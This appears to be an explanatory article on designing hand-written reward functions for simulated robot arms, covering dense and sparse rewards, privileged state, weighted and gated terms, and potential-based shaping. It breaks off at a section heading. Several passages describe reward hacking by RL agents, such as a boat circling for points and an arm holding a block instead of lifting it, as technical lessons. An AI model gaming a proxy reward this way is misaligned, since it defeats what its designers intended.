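# Hand-engineered rewards for robotic manipulation and the use of privileged state in training

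## Rewards, simulators and what a robot arm has to learn

A hand-engineered reward is a formula that a person writes to score a robot while it practises a task. These formulas are used in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries an action, receives a number, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher totals. Researchers in robotic manipulation, which deals with grasping and moving objects, often run the trials in a physics simulator, where repeated failures don't damage a real arm. In the simplest version of the method, the number is the program's only source of information about what the task is, so what the program learns depends heavily on how the formula is written.

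### One arm, one cube

Picking up a cube and moving it somewhere else is a standard first exercise. ManiSkill, a library of simulated robot tasks, fully defines one version in a single file, *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*. A red cube lies on a table at a random position and angle. A green sphere marks the goal, anywhere from table height to 30 centimetres above the table, so in most runs the arm has to hold the cube in the air. Each run, called an *episode*, starts with a new arrangement of the scene and gives the arm 50 time steps.

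The *state* of the scene at any step is everything about it that affects what happens next. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) requires the state to keep all the information from the past that helps predict the future. For the cube task, that includes at least the positions and speeds of the joints and the cube. An *observation* is what the robot's controller receives, and it can contain much less information. For example, a single photograph of the table does not show how fast the cube is moving.

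An *action* is the command sent to the arm. In the experiments of *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), it consists of seven numbers. Six specify a small change in the hand's position and tilt, and one controls the gripper. The *policy* is the learned rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next action.

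After each action the simulator computes the next state, and the *reward function* gives the learner a number for that step, the *reward*. Training tries to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the arm earns a single reward of 1 when it finishes, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. From the start of the episode, finishing at step 30 is worth $0.99^{29}$, or about 0.75. Finishing at step 50 is worth about 0.61, and never finishing is worth nothing. Discounting therefore gives the arm a reason to finish sooner. Lee counts the discount factor as part of the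 objective, and notes that a task with a fixed end can do without it by setting $\gamma$ to 1, which makes the reward worth the same whenever the arm finishes.

The target is the average return over many episodes, because the cube starts somewhere new each time and a policy in training usually acts with some deliberate randomness.

### What the designer wants, and two stand-ins for it

The designer of a cube-picking robot wants the arm to put the cube in the right place every time, without slamming into the table or crushing the cube. No line of code fully specifies this goal.

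The *success metric* is the test people use to judge the trained robot. In ManiSkill, the robot passes when the cube is within 2.5 centimetres of the goal and the arm's joints are almost still. This already leaves out some of what people want from the robot. The test doesn't check how hard the fingers squeeze or whether the cube is at rest, so in principle a cube thrown through the goal would count if the arm was still as it passed.

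The reward used in training is a separate function in the same file. At every step it returns a number between 0 and 5, based on how near the gripper is to the cube, whether the gripper is holding it, how near the cube is to the goal, and how still the arm is once the cube has arrived. Only a step that passes the success test earns the full 5, but a gripper that hovers beside the cube still earns some reward at every step, even though its success rate is zero. A rising return is therefore weak evidence that the robot works, and judging the robot also requires looking at the success rate.

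A reward of this sort is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward function and what the designer wants. Nearly every proxy has some mismatch, but it does no harm unless a policy reaches a situation where it matters. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that gets a high reward without doing what the designer intended.

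### Why success alone is a poor teacher

An obvious way to narrow the gap is to remove partial credit and give a reward only when the success test passes. This is a *sparse reward*, which arrives only when the task, or a stage of it, is complete. A *dense reward* varies at almost every step with some measure of progress. The advantage of a sparse reward is that a policy that earns a lot of success reward does pass the success test. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) contrasts this with hand-shaped dense rewards, which carry no such assurance.

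The difficulty is getting the first reward. At the start of training the policy is close to random and the arm jerks about. The gripper has to reach the cube, then close with the cube between its fingers, then carry it to the goal and stop there, in that order and within one episode. Suppose random motion completes each stage with probability 1 in 100, given that the earlier stages have gone well. Then the chance of success in an episode is

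$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

and success comes about once in a million episodes. Nor does a million episodes guarantee one: the chance of seeing no success at all in that many is about 37%. On a real arm that needs ten seconds per attempt, a million attempts take 116 days without a break. Add one more stage of the same difficulty, say opening a drawer first, and the odds drop to one in a hundred million. The probabilities here are made up, but any others would multiply in the same way.

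A reinforcement learning algorithm learns almost nothing before that first success. It makes actions more likely when the return after them was better than usual, so when every return is zero, an episode in which the fingers brushed the cube counts the same as one in which the arm never came near it. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes this problem for real-world manipulation, where a yes-or-no reward does very little to guide exploration. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried a success-only reward on picking up a Lego brick and stacking it on another, and learning made no progress.

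If each stage earns its own reward, the policy can learn from a lucky reach, which happens about once in a hundred episodes. Once the arm reaches reliably, a lucky grasp happens about as often, and once it grasps reliably, so does a lucky placement. In this idealised picture, the waiting times add up to about 300 episodes instead of multiplying to a million. The true figure is higher, because real training needs many lucky events at each stage and a clumsy grasp can spoil the placement, but the gap between 300 and a million leaves a lot of room for corrections. A reward that varies with distance gives even more feedback, because even two failed reaches get different scores. Lee argues for dense rewards because they supply feedback while successful episodes are rare and make it easier to work out which actions deserve the credit.

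The argument does not apply to every task. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push, slide, and pick and place objects using only a binary reward for completing the task, and the resulting policies also worked on a physical robot. Their method stores a failed episode a second time as if the object's final position had been the goal, so the arm can also learn from the episode as a success. This doesn't work when chance never produces anything resembling the goal. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* gives the example of towers of several blocks. Random motion almost never builds one, and the established hindsight methods of the time could not stack one reliably without human demonstrations.

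A newer way around the problem is to start with a policy that already produces sensible arm movements instead of random motion. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* does this with a vision-language-action model, a network built around a pretrained image-and-text model, and uses a plain 0-or-1 reward at the end of each episode. If such a policy completes each stage in the calculation above half the time, it succeeds in one episode out of eight, which is often enough to learn from a success-only reward.

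Progress signals have some value even then. *DenseReward* (2026) reports an experiment that added a learned estimate of progress to the simulator's success reward when training π0, another pretrained policy, on a set of simulated tasks. Success rates were competitive with or better than those from success-only training, a modest gain compared with the difference between learning and not learning at all. The exploration argument therefore applies most strongly to policies trained from scratch and to tasks with many stages.

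### What a simulator holds and what a robot senses

To reward progress towards the cube, a program has to compute the distance to it. This is trivial in a simulator, which stores the exact position and orientation of every object in the scene. To simulate motion, it also computes which surfaces touch and what forces act between them. One line of code can read any of these values at every step, without noise.

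A real arm has far less information. Sensors measure its joint angles, and one or more cameras provide images. Software has to infer the cube's position from those images, but the hand tends to cover the cube at the moment of the grasp. Accurate estimates from partly blocked views can be, in Lee's words, "notoriously difficult" to obtain.

In ManiSkill's file, the policy receives the cube's exact pose (its position and orientation) and the offsets from gripper to cube and from cube to goal only with "state" observations. A policy that works from the camera instead receives a 128 by 128 pixel image, the gripper's pose, the goal's position, and a flag for whether the gripper is holding the cube. Even this flag is somewhat privileged information. The developers mention in a code comment that in reality some people imitate it by checking whether the gripper can close fully.

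*Privileged information* is information available during training, usually from a simulator, that the deployed robot cannot observe. Lee's examples include exact velocities, contact forces and object poses. Whether something is privileged depends on the sensors on the robot and in its workspace. Joint angles rarely are, because nearly every arm measures its own. A cube's position stops being privileged if engineers fit the workspace with markers and tracking cameras. Equipment added like this so that a program can compute a reward is called *instrumentation*.

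A policy that takes privileged state as input will not run on a robot that lacks that information. Privileged state can also enter training through the reward function, where it is easier to overlook because the trained policy no longer needs the reward. For example, ManiSkill's dense reward uses the cube's exact position even when the policy receives only camera images.

This explains why designers write dense rewards with several terms. Separate terms for reaching, grasping and placing give a random policy something to improve on at every stage, and the measurements they need are readily available from the simulator. However, using multiple terms and relying on simulator measurements also raise two concerns.

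One problem is that the formula may reward the wrong thing. Every term creates its own incentive, and Lee lists wrong signs, poor scaling and forgotten failure conditions among the ways a policy can collect a high return without doing the task. Estimates of progress can also be wrong, and *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) warns that these errors can lead a policy towards states that look right but are failures.

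The reward may also depend on information that a real robot lacks. Popov and colleagues, whose set-up was simulated, acknowledged that locating the bricks on a real table might require extra instrumentation. To continue training on the physical arm, a laboratory then has to install the sensors or find another way to score the arm's attempts. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* describes HIL-SERL, a system for training real robots that uses a small image classifier to judge whether the task is done, which again gives a sparse reward.

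## The terms of a hand-written manipulation reward and how they are combined

Most hand-written rewards for picking up and moving objects draw on the same few terms. Each term is a number computed from one or two measurements of the scene, and a rule combines these numbers into the reward for each step.

### The usual terms

A *reaching* term is computed from the distance between the gripper and the object, usually measured from the point where the fingertips would meet. Its purpose is to bring a randomly moving hand to the object.

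With a reaching term alone, an arm earns no further reward once its open fingers are around the cube, so designers add a *grasping* term. A program can test for a grasp in several ways, none of them perfect. In the Lego-stacking reward of Popov and colleagues, a brick counts as held when it is at least 3 centimetres above the table, because only the gripper could keep it there. *FOCUS* (Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar, 2026), a paper on training camera-guided policies with some help from simulator state, prints the reward code for five tasks, which includes two other tests. For a pick-and-place task, the code checks for a contact force on the object and for fingers that are more than half closed. For a lifting task, it does not check for contact and rewards closing the fingers whenever the hand is within 7 centimetres of the cube, so a gripper that closes on air just above the cube also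 earns the reward.

A *lifting* term is based on the object's height. It encourages the policy to raise the arm from the table, and it is harder to get by accident than the finger-closing reward, because closing the fingers on air doesn't lift the object.

A *goal* term measures the distance between the object and its destination. In pick-and-place tasks, it usually applies only while the arm is holding the object, because otherwise the arm could earn part of this reward by pushing the object along the table.

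A *success bonus* rewards the robot when it passes the task's success test. The bonus separates "finished" from "nearly finished", which the smoother terms do badly because an object 1 centimetre from its goal may already earn 90% of the goal reward. If the robot receives the bonus at every step after success, finishing early also increases its total reward.

The remaining terms are penalties on how the arm moves. A typical set looks like this:

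$$-\,w_\tau \sum_j \tau_j^2 \;-\; w_v \sum_j \dot q_j^2 \;-\; w_a \lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$, $\dot q_j$ is its speed, $a_t$ is the current action, and the three $w$'s are weights. The torque penalty discourages straining and pressing hard, and the speed penalty discourages violent swings. The last penalty discourages jerky commands, which a simulator can execute without trouble but which wear out real gearboxes. Because the changes are squared, one large change is penalized much more than many small ones over the same range. A command that jumps from −1 to 1 in a single step gives a squared change of 4, while twenty equal steps of 0.1 give squared changes that add up to only 0.2.

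Penalties favour some ways of doing the task over others, but they don't help the arm discover it. An arm that never moves avoids the speed and jerkiness penalties entirely, so their weights have to be small compared with the reward the arm can get by attempting the task early in training. Some penalties apply to posture instead of motion. Pavlichenko and Behnke (2023), in *Dexterous Pre-grasp Manipulation for Human-like Functional Categorical Grasping*, penalise arm poses with low manipulability, from which the arm can't easily move its hand in every direction.

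### Turning a distance into a reward

The simplest way to reward closeness is to use the negative distance as the reward. *Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training* (Nagpal, Krishnan and Yu, 2020) added penalties of this kind to a standard simulated task whose default reward was a small penalty for every step until success. The added terms penalised the hand's distance from the goal along each axis, weighting the x-axis ten times and the y-axis five times as heavily as the z-axis. Training converged after about 400 epochs (rounds of training), compared with about 650 for the default. The paper gives one approximate figure for each reward and no spread over repeated runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

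The penalties were difficult to scale. The distance penalties worked best when they were made ten times larger. A second design applied a fixed penalty for each axis on which the hand was off target. These penalties had to be reduced to a tenth of their original values, at which the arm avoided moving vertically at all.

Part of the difficulty is that raw distance has no upper limit. If the cube rolls to the far end of the table, the distance term can swamp everything else in the reward. Every centimetre also counts the same, although the last few usually decide whether a grasp works. Designers therefore often pass the distance through a *kernel*, a function that equals 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Two kernels are especially common:

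$$1-\tanh(k\,d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{-d/\sigma}$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, starts at 0 and levels off at 1. The constants $k$ and $\sigma$ set the distance over which the reward falls. With $d$ in metres, $k = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ both give a length scale of 10 centimetres.

| Distance | $-d$ | $1-\tanh(10d)$ | $e^{-d/0.1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | −0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |
| 30 cm | −0.30 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
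| 10 cm | −0.10 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 5 cm | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 3 cm | −0.03 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 1 cm | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 cm | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both kernels have a known maximum, so a designer can work out in advance that a lifting reward of 2 per step is more than the robot can earn per step by hovering. They also give most of their reward close to the target, where precision matters. Under the tanh kernel, closing the last 5 centimetres adds 0.46 to the reward, while moving from 30 to 25 centimetres adds less than 0.01.

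The second figure also shows that the kernel is almost flat far from the object, so a hand that starts half a metre away gets very little guidance. The exponential $e^{-kd}$ gives more guidance there because it decays more slowly. At large distances, $1-\tanh(kd)$ is approximately $2e^{-2kd}$, whose exponent grows twice as fast. A longer length scale gives more guidance at a distance but makes the reward less steep near the target.

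Pavlichenko and Behnke avoid the flat tail by rewarding the change in distance:

$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_{\max}}$$

The denominator, $d_{\max}$, is the furthest the hand can travel in one step. The arm moves at up to 1 metre per second and acts 30 times a second, so $d_{\max}$ is about 3.3 centimetres. Wherever the hand is, moving 1 centimetre closer adds 0.3 to the reward, moving 1 centimetre away subtracts 0.3, and staying at the same distance adds nothing. Without discounting, the total depends only on the first and last distances. An arm that starts 30 centimetres away and arrives receives a total of 9, whatever route it takes.

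Pavlichenko and Behnke apply the same idea to the hand's rotation. They also scale each of the reward's four main components to between −1 and 1, which lets them add the components without weights. With this reward, a simulated five-fingered hand learned from scratch to shift and turn drills, spray bottles and mugs until it could grip them as a person would to use them. Training took less than three hours on one GPU. They did not test the policy on a real hand.

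### Rewards in stages

A designer who has the terms still has to decide how they interact. One option is to let a single term apply at a time and raise the reward at each stage. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, used a compact example for a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to lift a 5-centimetre block 4 centimetres off a table:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-\tanh(10d) & \text{while the hand is reaching} \\ 1 & \text{once the gripper holds the block} \\ 2.25 & \text{once the block is in the air} \end{cases}$$

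The distance $d$ runs from the centre of the gripper to the centre of the block. The reward per step is 0.24 at 10 centimetres, 0.54 at 5 and 0.71 at 3. It would be 1 for a perfectly centred hand even with its fingers open, so the grasp stage adds little on its own. At 1 centimetre, for example, closing the fingers raises the reward from 0.90 to 1. The jump to 2.25 is a much larger incentive.

Episodes last 200 steps. An arm that hovers 3 centimetres from the block throughout collects a total reward of about 142 before discounting. An arm that takes 50 steps to lift the block and holds it in the air for the other 150 collects at least 337.

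Luo and colleagues also combined two rewards over time. Their method, Dense2Sparse, starts training with a dense reward and switches after a set number of episodes to a sparse reward that depends only on events: 0 while reaching, 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. They estimated the block's position from a camera, with an average error of about 1.4 centimetres, and this error carries over into any reward that varies with distance. They argue that noise hardly affects the yes-or-no judgements used in the sparse reward.

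On a simpler reaching task, with three training runs per condition, switching gave a slightly higher final return than staying with the dense reward. Both reached a 100% success rate, and training on the sparse reward alone reached 95%, so the task was too easy to show much difference in success rate.

### Which stages does the arm need?

Popov and colleagues tested this question directly in their Lego experiment. The simulated arm, with six joints and three fingers, had 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, to stack the bricks. The policy received the exact positions of both bricks. The reward had three fixed levels:

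- 0.125 when the point between the fingertips was inside a box around the first brick
- 0.25 when the first brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table
- 1.0 when the bricks were stacked

Two smooth terms rewarded partial progress. One rose from 0 to 0.125 as the hand approached the first brick. The other applied only during a grasp and rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached the right spot on the second one. An arm that held the brick still for a whole episode could therefore collect a return of at most 37.5, and one that carried it to the second brick without stacking it could collect at most 75. Popov and colleagues treated an average return above 100 as a sign that a policy stacked reliably.

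They compared four combinations of these components. For each, they trained ten policies with different random initial network weights and tuned only the learning rate.

| Reward | Components | What the arm learned |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | Stack | No progress |
| Grasp shaping | Grasp, stack | To grasp, very slowly |
| Reach and grasp shaping | Reach, grasp, stack | To grasp much sooner, but nothing beyond that |
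| Full composite shaping | All three levels and both smooth terms | To stack the bricks |

The third row is the most informative because its policies had a reward for every named stage of the task and still stalled with the brick in the gripper. After a grasp, the reward increased again only when the brick landed on the other one in close alignment, so moving it nearer earned nothing. The second smooth term rewards that approach. The experiment doesn't fully isolate its effect, because the last condition added both smooth terms at once, but this term more likely explains the improvement, since the stall came after the grasp. The final design took some work because earlier versions of the terms taught the arm several unwanted behaviours.

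Popov and colleagues also solved the task with simpler rewards by changing where episodes began. When some episodes started with the brick already in the gripper, even grasp shaping produced some policies that could stack. When episodes started at random points along the path of a controller they had trained earlier, the success-only reward was enough, and all training runs learned to stack within 1 million steps. The smooth terms help the arm reach states from which success is likely, so a designer who can start the arm in those states can use a simpler reward.

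Another option is to train the stages as separate skills. Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017) did this on a similar stacking task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*. Each skill had its own simpler reward, and a higher-level policy learned which skill to use next. They report solving the task in 22,000 steps, against about 1 million for Popov and colleagues. In both cases, training started from existing solutions to parts of the task, so neither figure includes all the training needed to learn stacking from scratch.

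### Weighted sums and gates

A more common arrangement keeps all the terms active and adds them with weights:

$$r = \sum_i w_i\, r_i$$

A *gate* is a factor that multiplies a term and is 0 until some condition holds, so the term counts only from then on. The Lift-Cube task in *FOCUS* uses both devices. The arm has to pick up a cube and bring it to a goal position in the air. In the table, $d$ is the distance from hand to cube, $D$ the distance from cube to goal, and $z$ the height of the cube, all in metres.

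| Term | What it computes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | $e^{-d/0.1}$ | 10 |
| Close the fingers | Within 7 cm, how far the fingers have closed; further away, 0.1 × how far they are open | 8 |
| Lift (step) | 1 if $z$ is above 0.04 | 15 |
| Lift (smooth) | An S-shaped curve centred on $z = 0.02$, plus 0.5 above 0.10 | 5 |
| Goal (coarse) | Gate × $e^{-D/0.3}$ | 16 |
| Goal (fine) | Gate × $e^{-D/0.05}$ | 10 |
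| Success | The success test | $10^{-16}$ |

The gate on the goal terms is 0 while the cube is below 4 centimetres, rises linearly with height, and is 1 from 9 centimetres upwards. The weight on the success term is too small to affect learning in practice, so Lift-Cube effectively has no success bonus, and the steep fine-grained goal term serves as the bonus instead. In the listings for two of the other tasks, the corresponding success function only counts successes and returns zero.

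The weights are easier to understand as totals. Suppose the centre of the cube is at a height of 2 centimetres when the cube rests on the table, and the goal is at 12 centimetres.

| Situation | Reach | Fingers | Lift | Goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand 30 cm from the cube, fingers open | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Hand around the cube, fingers open | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Hand around the cube, fingers closed | 10 | 8 | 2.5 | 0 | 20.5 |
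| Cube 12 cm up, 20 cm to the side of the goal | 10 | 8 | 22.4 | 8.4 | 48.8 |
| Cube at the goal | 10 | 8 | 22.4 | 26 | 66.4 |

The reward rises with each stage, and lifting the cube into the air adds the most, about 28 points. This makes a lift worth attempting even though it might fail, since a failed lift loses at most the 18 points for reaching and closing. Moving the cube the remaining 20 centimetres to the goal adds about 18 more.

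The reward combines a coarse goal term, which has a long length scale, with a fine goal term, which has a short one, so that it doesn't rely on a single scale. When the cube moves from 30 to 25 centimetres from the goal, the coarse term adds 1.1 points and the fine term adds 0.04. Over the last 5 centimetres, the coarse term adds 2.5 and the fine term 6.3.

The listing has no penalty on torque, speed or jerky motion. A violent lift scores as well as a gentle one, and a faster lift scores better because the higher rewards start sooner. This does no harm in a simulator, but the motion might not be safe on a real arm.

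Larger weights don't always mean greater influence. In the Push-Cube reward from the same paper, the reaching term has a weight of 20 and the term for moving the cube to its target has a weight of 1. Pushing the cube from 20 centimetres away to within 2 centimetres of the target adds only about 0.7 points per step, while letting the hand drift 1 centimetre from the cube can lower the reward by about 2. Yet policies that acted on exact simulator state succeeded in 97% of test episodes, probably because the terms rarely conflict, since a hand that is pushing a cube is already next to it. Weights matter most when the arm can increase one term only by reducing another.

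A detailed reward also doesn't guarantee reliable learning. On Lift-Cube, policies that acted on exact simulator state averaged 56% success over two training runs, and only one of the runs reached 50% during training. The same reward produced 98% success with the training method that Grigorov and colleagues propose. They list sensitivity to task-specific reward engineering as a limitation of their work. Two runs per method are too few to separate the effect of the reward from luck.

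In pick-and-place, the arm has to let go of the object at the end, so the reward needs a record that the arm has carried it. In the code for that task, the transport reward counts only while the arm is carrying the object, which requires contact, closed fingers, enough height and a hand within 8 centimetres. The release bonus can't use the same condition, because the arm stops carrying the object when it lets go. The code therefore uses a *latch*, a stored flag that turns on the first time the arm carries the object and stays on. The release bonus requires this flag, an object in the right place and open fingers, so an object that reaches the target without leaving the table's surface doesn't qualify.

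### From a script to a set of conditions

Gates and latches can make a reward prescribe every step of a movement. Designers reused such a reward in Meta-World, a library of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes the library's two sets of rewards, V1 and V2.

The developers wrote V1 for one task, in which the arm picks up an object and places it on the far side of a wall. The reward guided the gripper in a fixed sequence to move above the object and open, descend, close, rise high enough to clear any wall, move above the goal, and descend again. For the other tasks, the developers deleted the steps each task didn't need. For reaching, for example, they kept only the part about approaching the goal. This worked reasonably well on some tasks, but on others, optimising the reward never led to a high success rate.

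V1's reward function also used a latch, a stored flag recording that the gripper had closed on the object, to keep it closed later. Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes a *Markovian* reward, which depends only on the current state and action. The hidden flag violates this assumption because two identical arrangements of arm and object can earn different rewards depending on what happened earlier, and a policy that observes only the present can't tell the two cases apart.

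For V2, the developers wrote about 50 mostly separate reward functions with four aims. The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO should reach a high success rate on every task within 20 million steps. The rewards should be "minimally opinionated", so that the arm makes no movement that obviously comes from the reward instead of the task, such as rising to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. The rewards should also have similar scales across tasks, and all of them should be Markovian.

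To meet these aims, they used *fuzzy logic*, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Each function consists of geometric conditions such as "the hand is near the object" or "the object is above the table". An S-shaped curve usually converts each condition to a number that stays low while the condition fails and quickly approaches 1 when it holds. When either of two conditions will do, V2 adds them with weights. When both must hold, it uses the *Hamacher product*, which has the standard form

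$$H(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

Suppose the hand is close to the object, with a score of 0.9, but the fingers have barely closed, with a score of 0.2. Then

$$H(0.9,\,0.2) = \frac{0.18}{1.1-0.18} \approx 0.20$$

If the hand's position scores 0.9 and its finger closure scores 0.2, an equally weighted average gives 0.55, even though the hand isn't holding anything. Under the Hamacher product, nearly all the available improvement comes from the lower-scoring term. Perfecting the hand's position raises the combined score by less than 0.01, while closing the fingers until they also score 0.9 raises it from about 0.20 to 0.82.

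Ordinary multiplication has a similar effect, but the result shrinks faster as conditions are added. Three conditions that each score 0.5 give 0.125 when multiplied and 0.25 with the Hamacher product. Under both rules, a condition that scores 1 leaves the combined score unchanged, which helps with the second aim. For example, a "keep away from the wall" condition affects the reward only near the wall.

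The developers multiplied the final score by 10, which seemed to help PPO. V2 rewards therefore run from about 0.1 to 10 on every task, whereas the V1 reward for pick-and-place peaked at around 1,200 per step. This difference later made published results harder to compare. With the V2 rewards, PPO reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

That figure partly reflects the method, because the developers added conditions to a task's reward until PPO performed as well as they wanted. It shows that people can write a workable reward for nearly every task in the set, but it is weaker evidence that the same rewards would suit a different algorithm. Each added condition also adds an assumption about how the arm should do the task, which works against the aim of being minimally opinionated. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that the first three aims were difficult to achieve perfectly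 at the same time.

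## How added reward terms change what the robot learns

Designers add shaping terms to help a robot learn a task, but the learning algorithm optimizes total reward and doesn't separate these terms from the reward for completing the task. If an arm can earn more reward by repeating an intermediate step than by finishing, training pushes it towards repeating that step.

### Holding the cube or lifting it

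The lifting reward that Luo and colleagues used gives 1 for each step in which the gripper holds the block and 2.25 for each step in which the block is in the air. Suppose the gripper has just closed and 100 steps remain. One policy keeps the block on the table. Another lifts it immediately and holds it up until the episode ends. Without discounting, their returns are:

| | Hold on the table | Lift |
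|---|---|---|
| The episode ends at success | 100 | 2.25 |
| The episode runs on | 100 | 225 |

Luo and colleagues used episodes of fixed length, so lifting was the better choice. Many other set-ups stop an episode when the robot first reaches the goal, which Grześ (2017) describes as common practice in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. With only that change, the same formula teaches the arm to keep its fingers around the block without lifting it. The termination rule is therefore part of the objective, even though it is usually coded separately from the reward.

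Discounting doesn't remove the problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, holding for 100 steps has a return of 63.4, still far more than the 2.25 for lifting. Lifting would have the higher return only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.56, and at that value a reward ten steps away is discounted to 0.3% of its size.

Strictly, the best policy when success ends the episode is to hold the block for 99 steps and lift it on the last one, for a return of 101.25. The success rate alone would not show this delay. But the final lift adds only 1.25 to a total of 100, so the reward only weakly favors getting the lift right.

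### Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a class of shaping terms that avoids this problem. The designer first chooses a *potential* $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state. For example, the potential might be minus the distance from the hand to the cube. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

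$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a reward, and moving back down brings a penalty. By the theorem, adding $F$ to a reward function leaves its optimal policies unchanged.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. After discounting, they are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

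The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. If $G$ is the original return, the new return is

$$G' = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The policy has no influence on the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the other term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, whatever the physics of the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the ordering of all policies.

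In the cube example, the arm now gains nothing overall by holding the cube without lifting it. Suppose lifting the cube earns 2.25 once and ends the episode. Let the potential be 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise, including after the episode ends. Without discounting, closing the gripper on the cube earns 1 and each further step of holding earns 0. If time runs out, the potential falls back to 0 and the arm loses the 1 it had gained, for a total of 0. If the arm lifts the cube, the final step earns 2.25 minus 1, which brings the total to 2.25. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the arm loses 0.01 per step of holding, a prompt lift is worth 2.23, and never lifting is still worth exactly 0. The arm is still rewarded for grasping before it has ever lifted anything.

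Potential-based shaping also removes the incentive to repeat a cycle of actions for reward. If a designer gives 1 for each new grasp and deducts nothing for letting go, an arm that opens and closes its fingers on alternate steps can collect 50 in 100 steps. Potential-based shaping prevents this fault by deducting the reward for the grasp at each release. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an early case of it, in which a simulated bicycle collected rewards for progress by riding in circles. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the route. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

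A single step can still earn a reward without making progress. If the potential is minus the distance in metres, a hand that hovers 30 centimetres from the cube earns 0.003 at every step with $\gamma = 0.99$. Over an endless episode, the discounted total is 0.3, the same as for a hand that goes straight to the cube from the same position. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that steps around a loop may each earn a positive reward, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

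### What the theorem leaves open

The proof that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy needs care when episodes end, because the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can remain and depends on what the policy did. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaped reward is about 110 for the first ending and 990 for the second.

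Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. This includes a state reached at the time limit, although the same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs midway through another episode. A near miss and a complete failure therefore receive the same total shaping reward, because an arm that nearly finishes earns rewards for progress along the way and then loses them all on the last step.

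The theorem also concerns the best policy, which training may never find. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how shaping affects training itself. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return that will follow each action. Wiewiora proved that a learner whose initial estimates are based on the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential is in effect a first guess at how promising each state is.

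If the potential $\Phi(s)$ equalled the best return achievable from $s$, the learner would only need to look one step ahead, because the best action would have an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action would have a negative one. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. A poorly chosen potential can slow learning. For example, if a wall stands between the hand and the cube, a potential based on straight-line distance penalises the first part of the detour. Going round the wall is still the best policy, but the learner has to discover this despite the shaping.

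Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that shaping terms without the potential form may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping* states this qualification explicitly. A reward without that form can still be adequate for a particular task, as the lifting reward is when episodes run on, but it has no general guarantee of preserving the optimal policy.

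### Why most manipulation rewards lack this form

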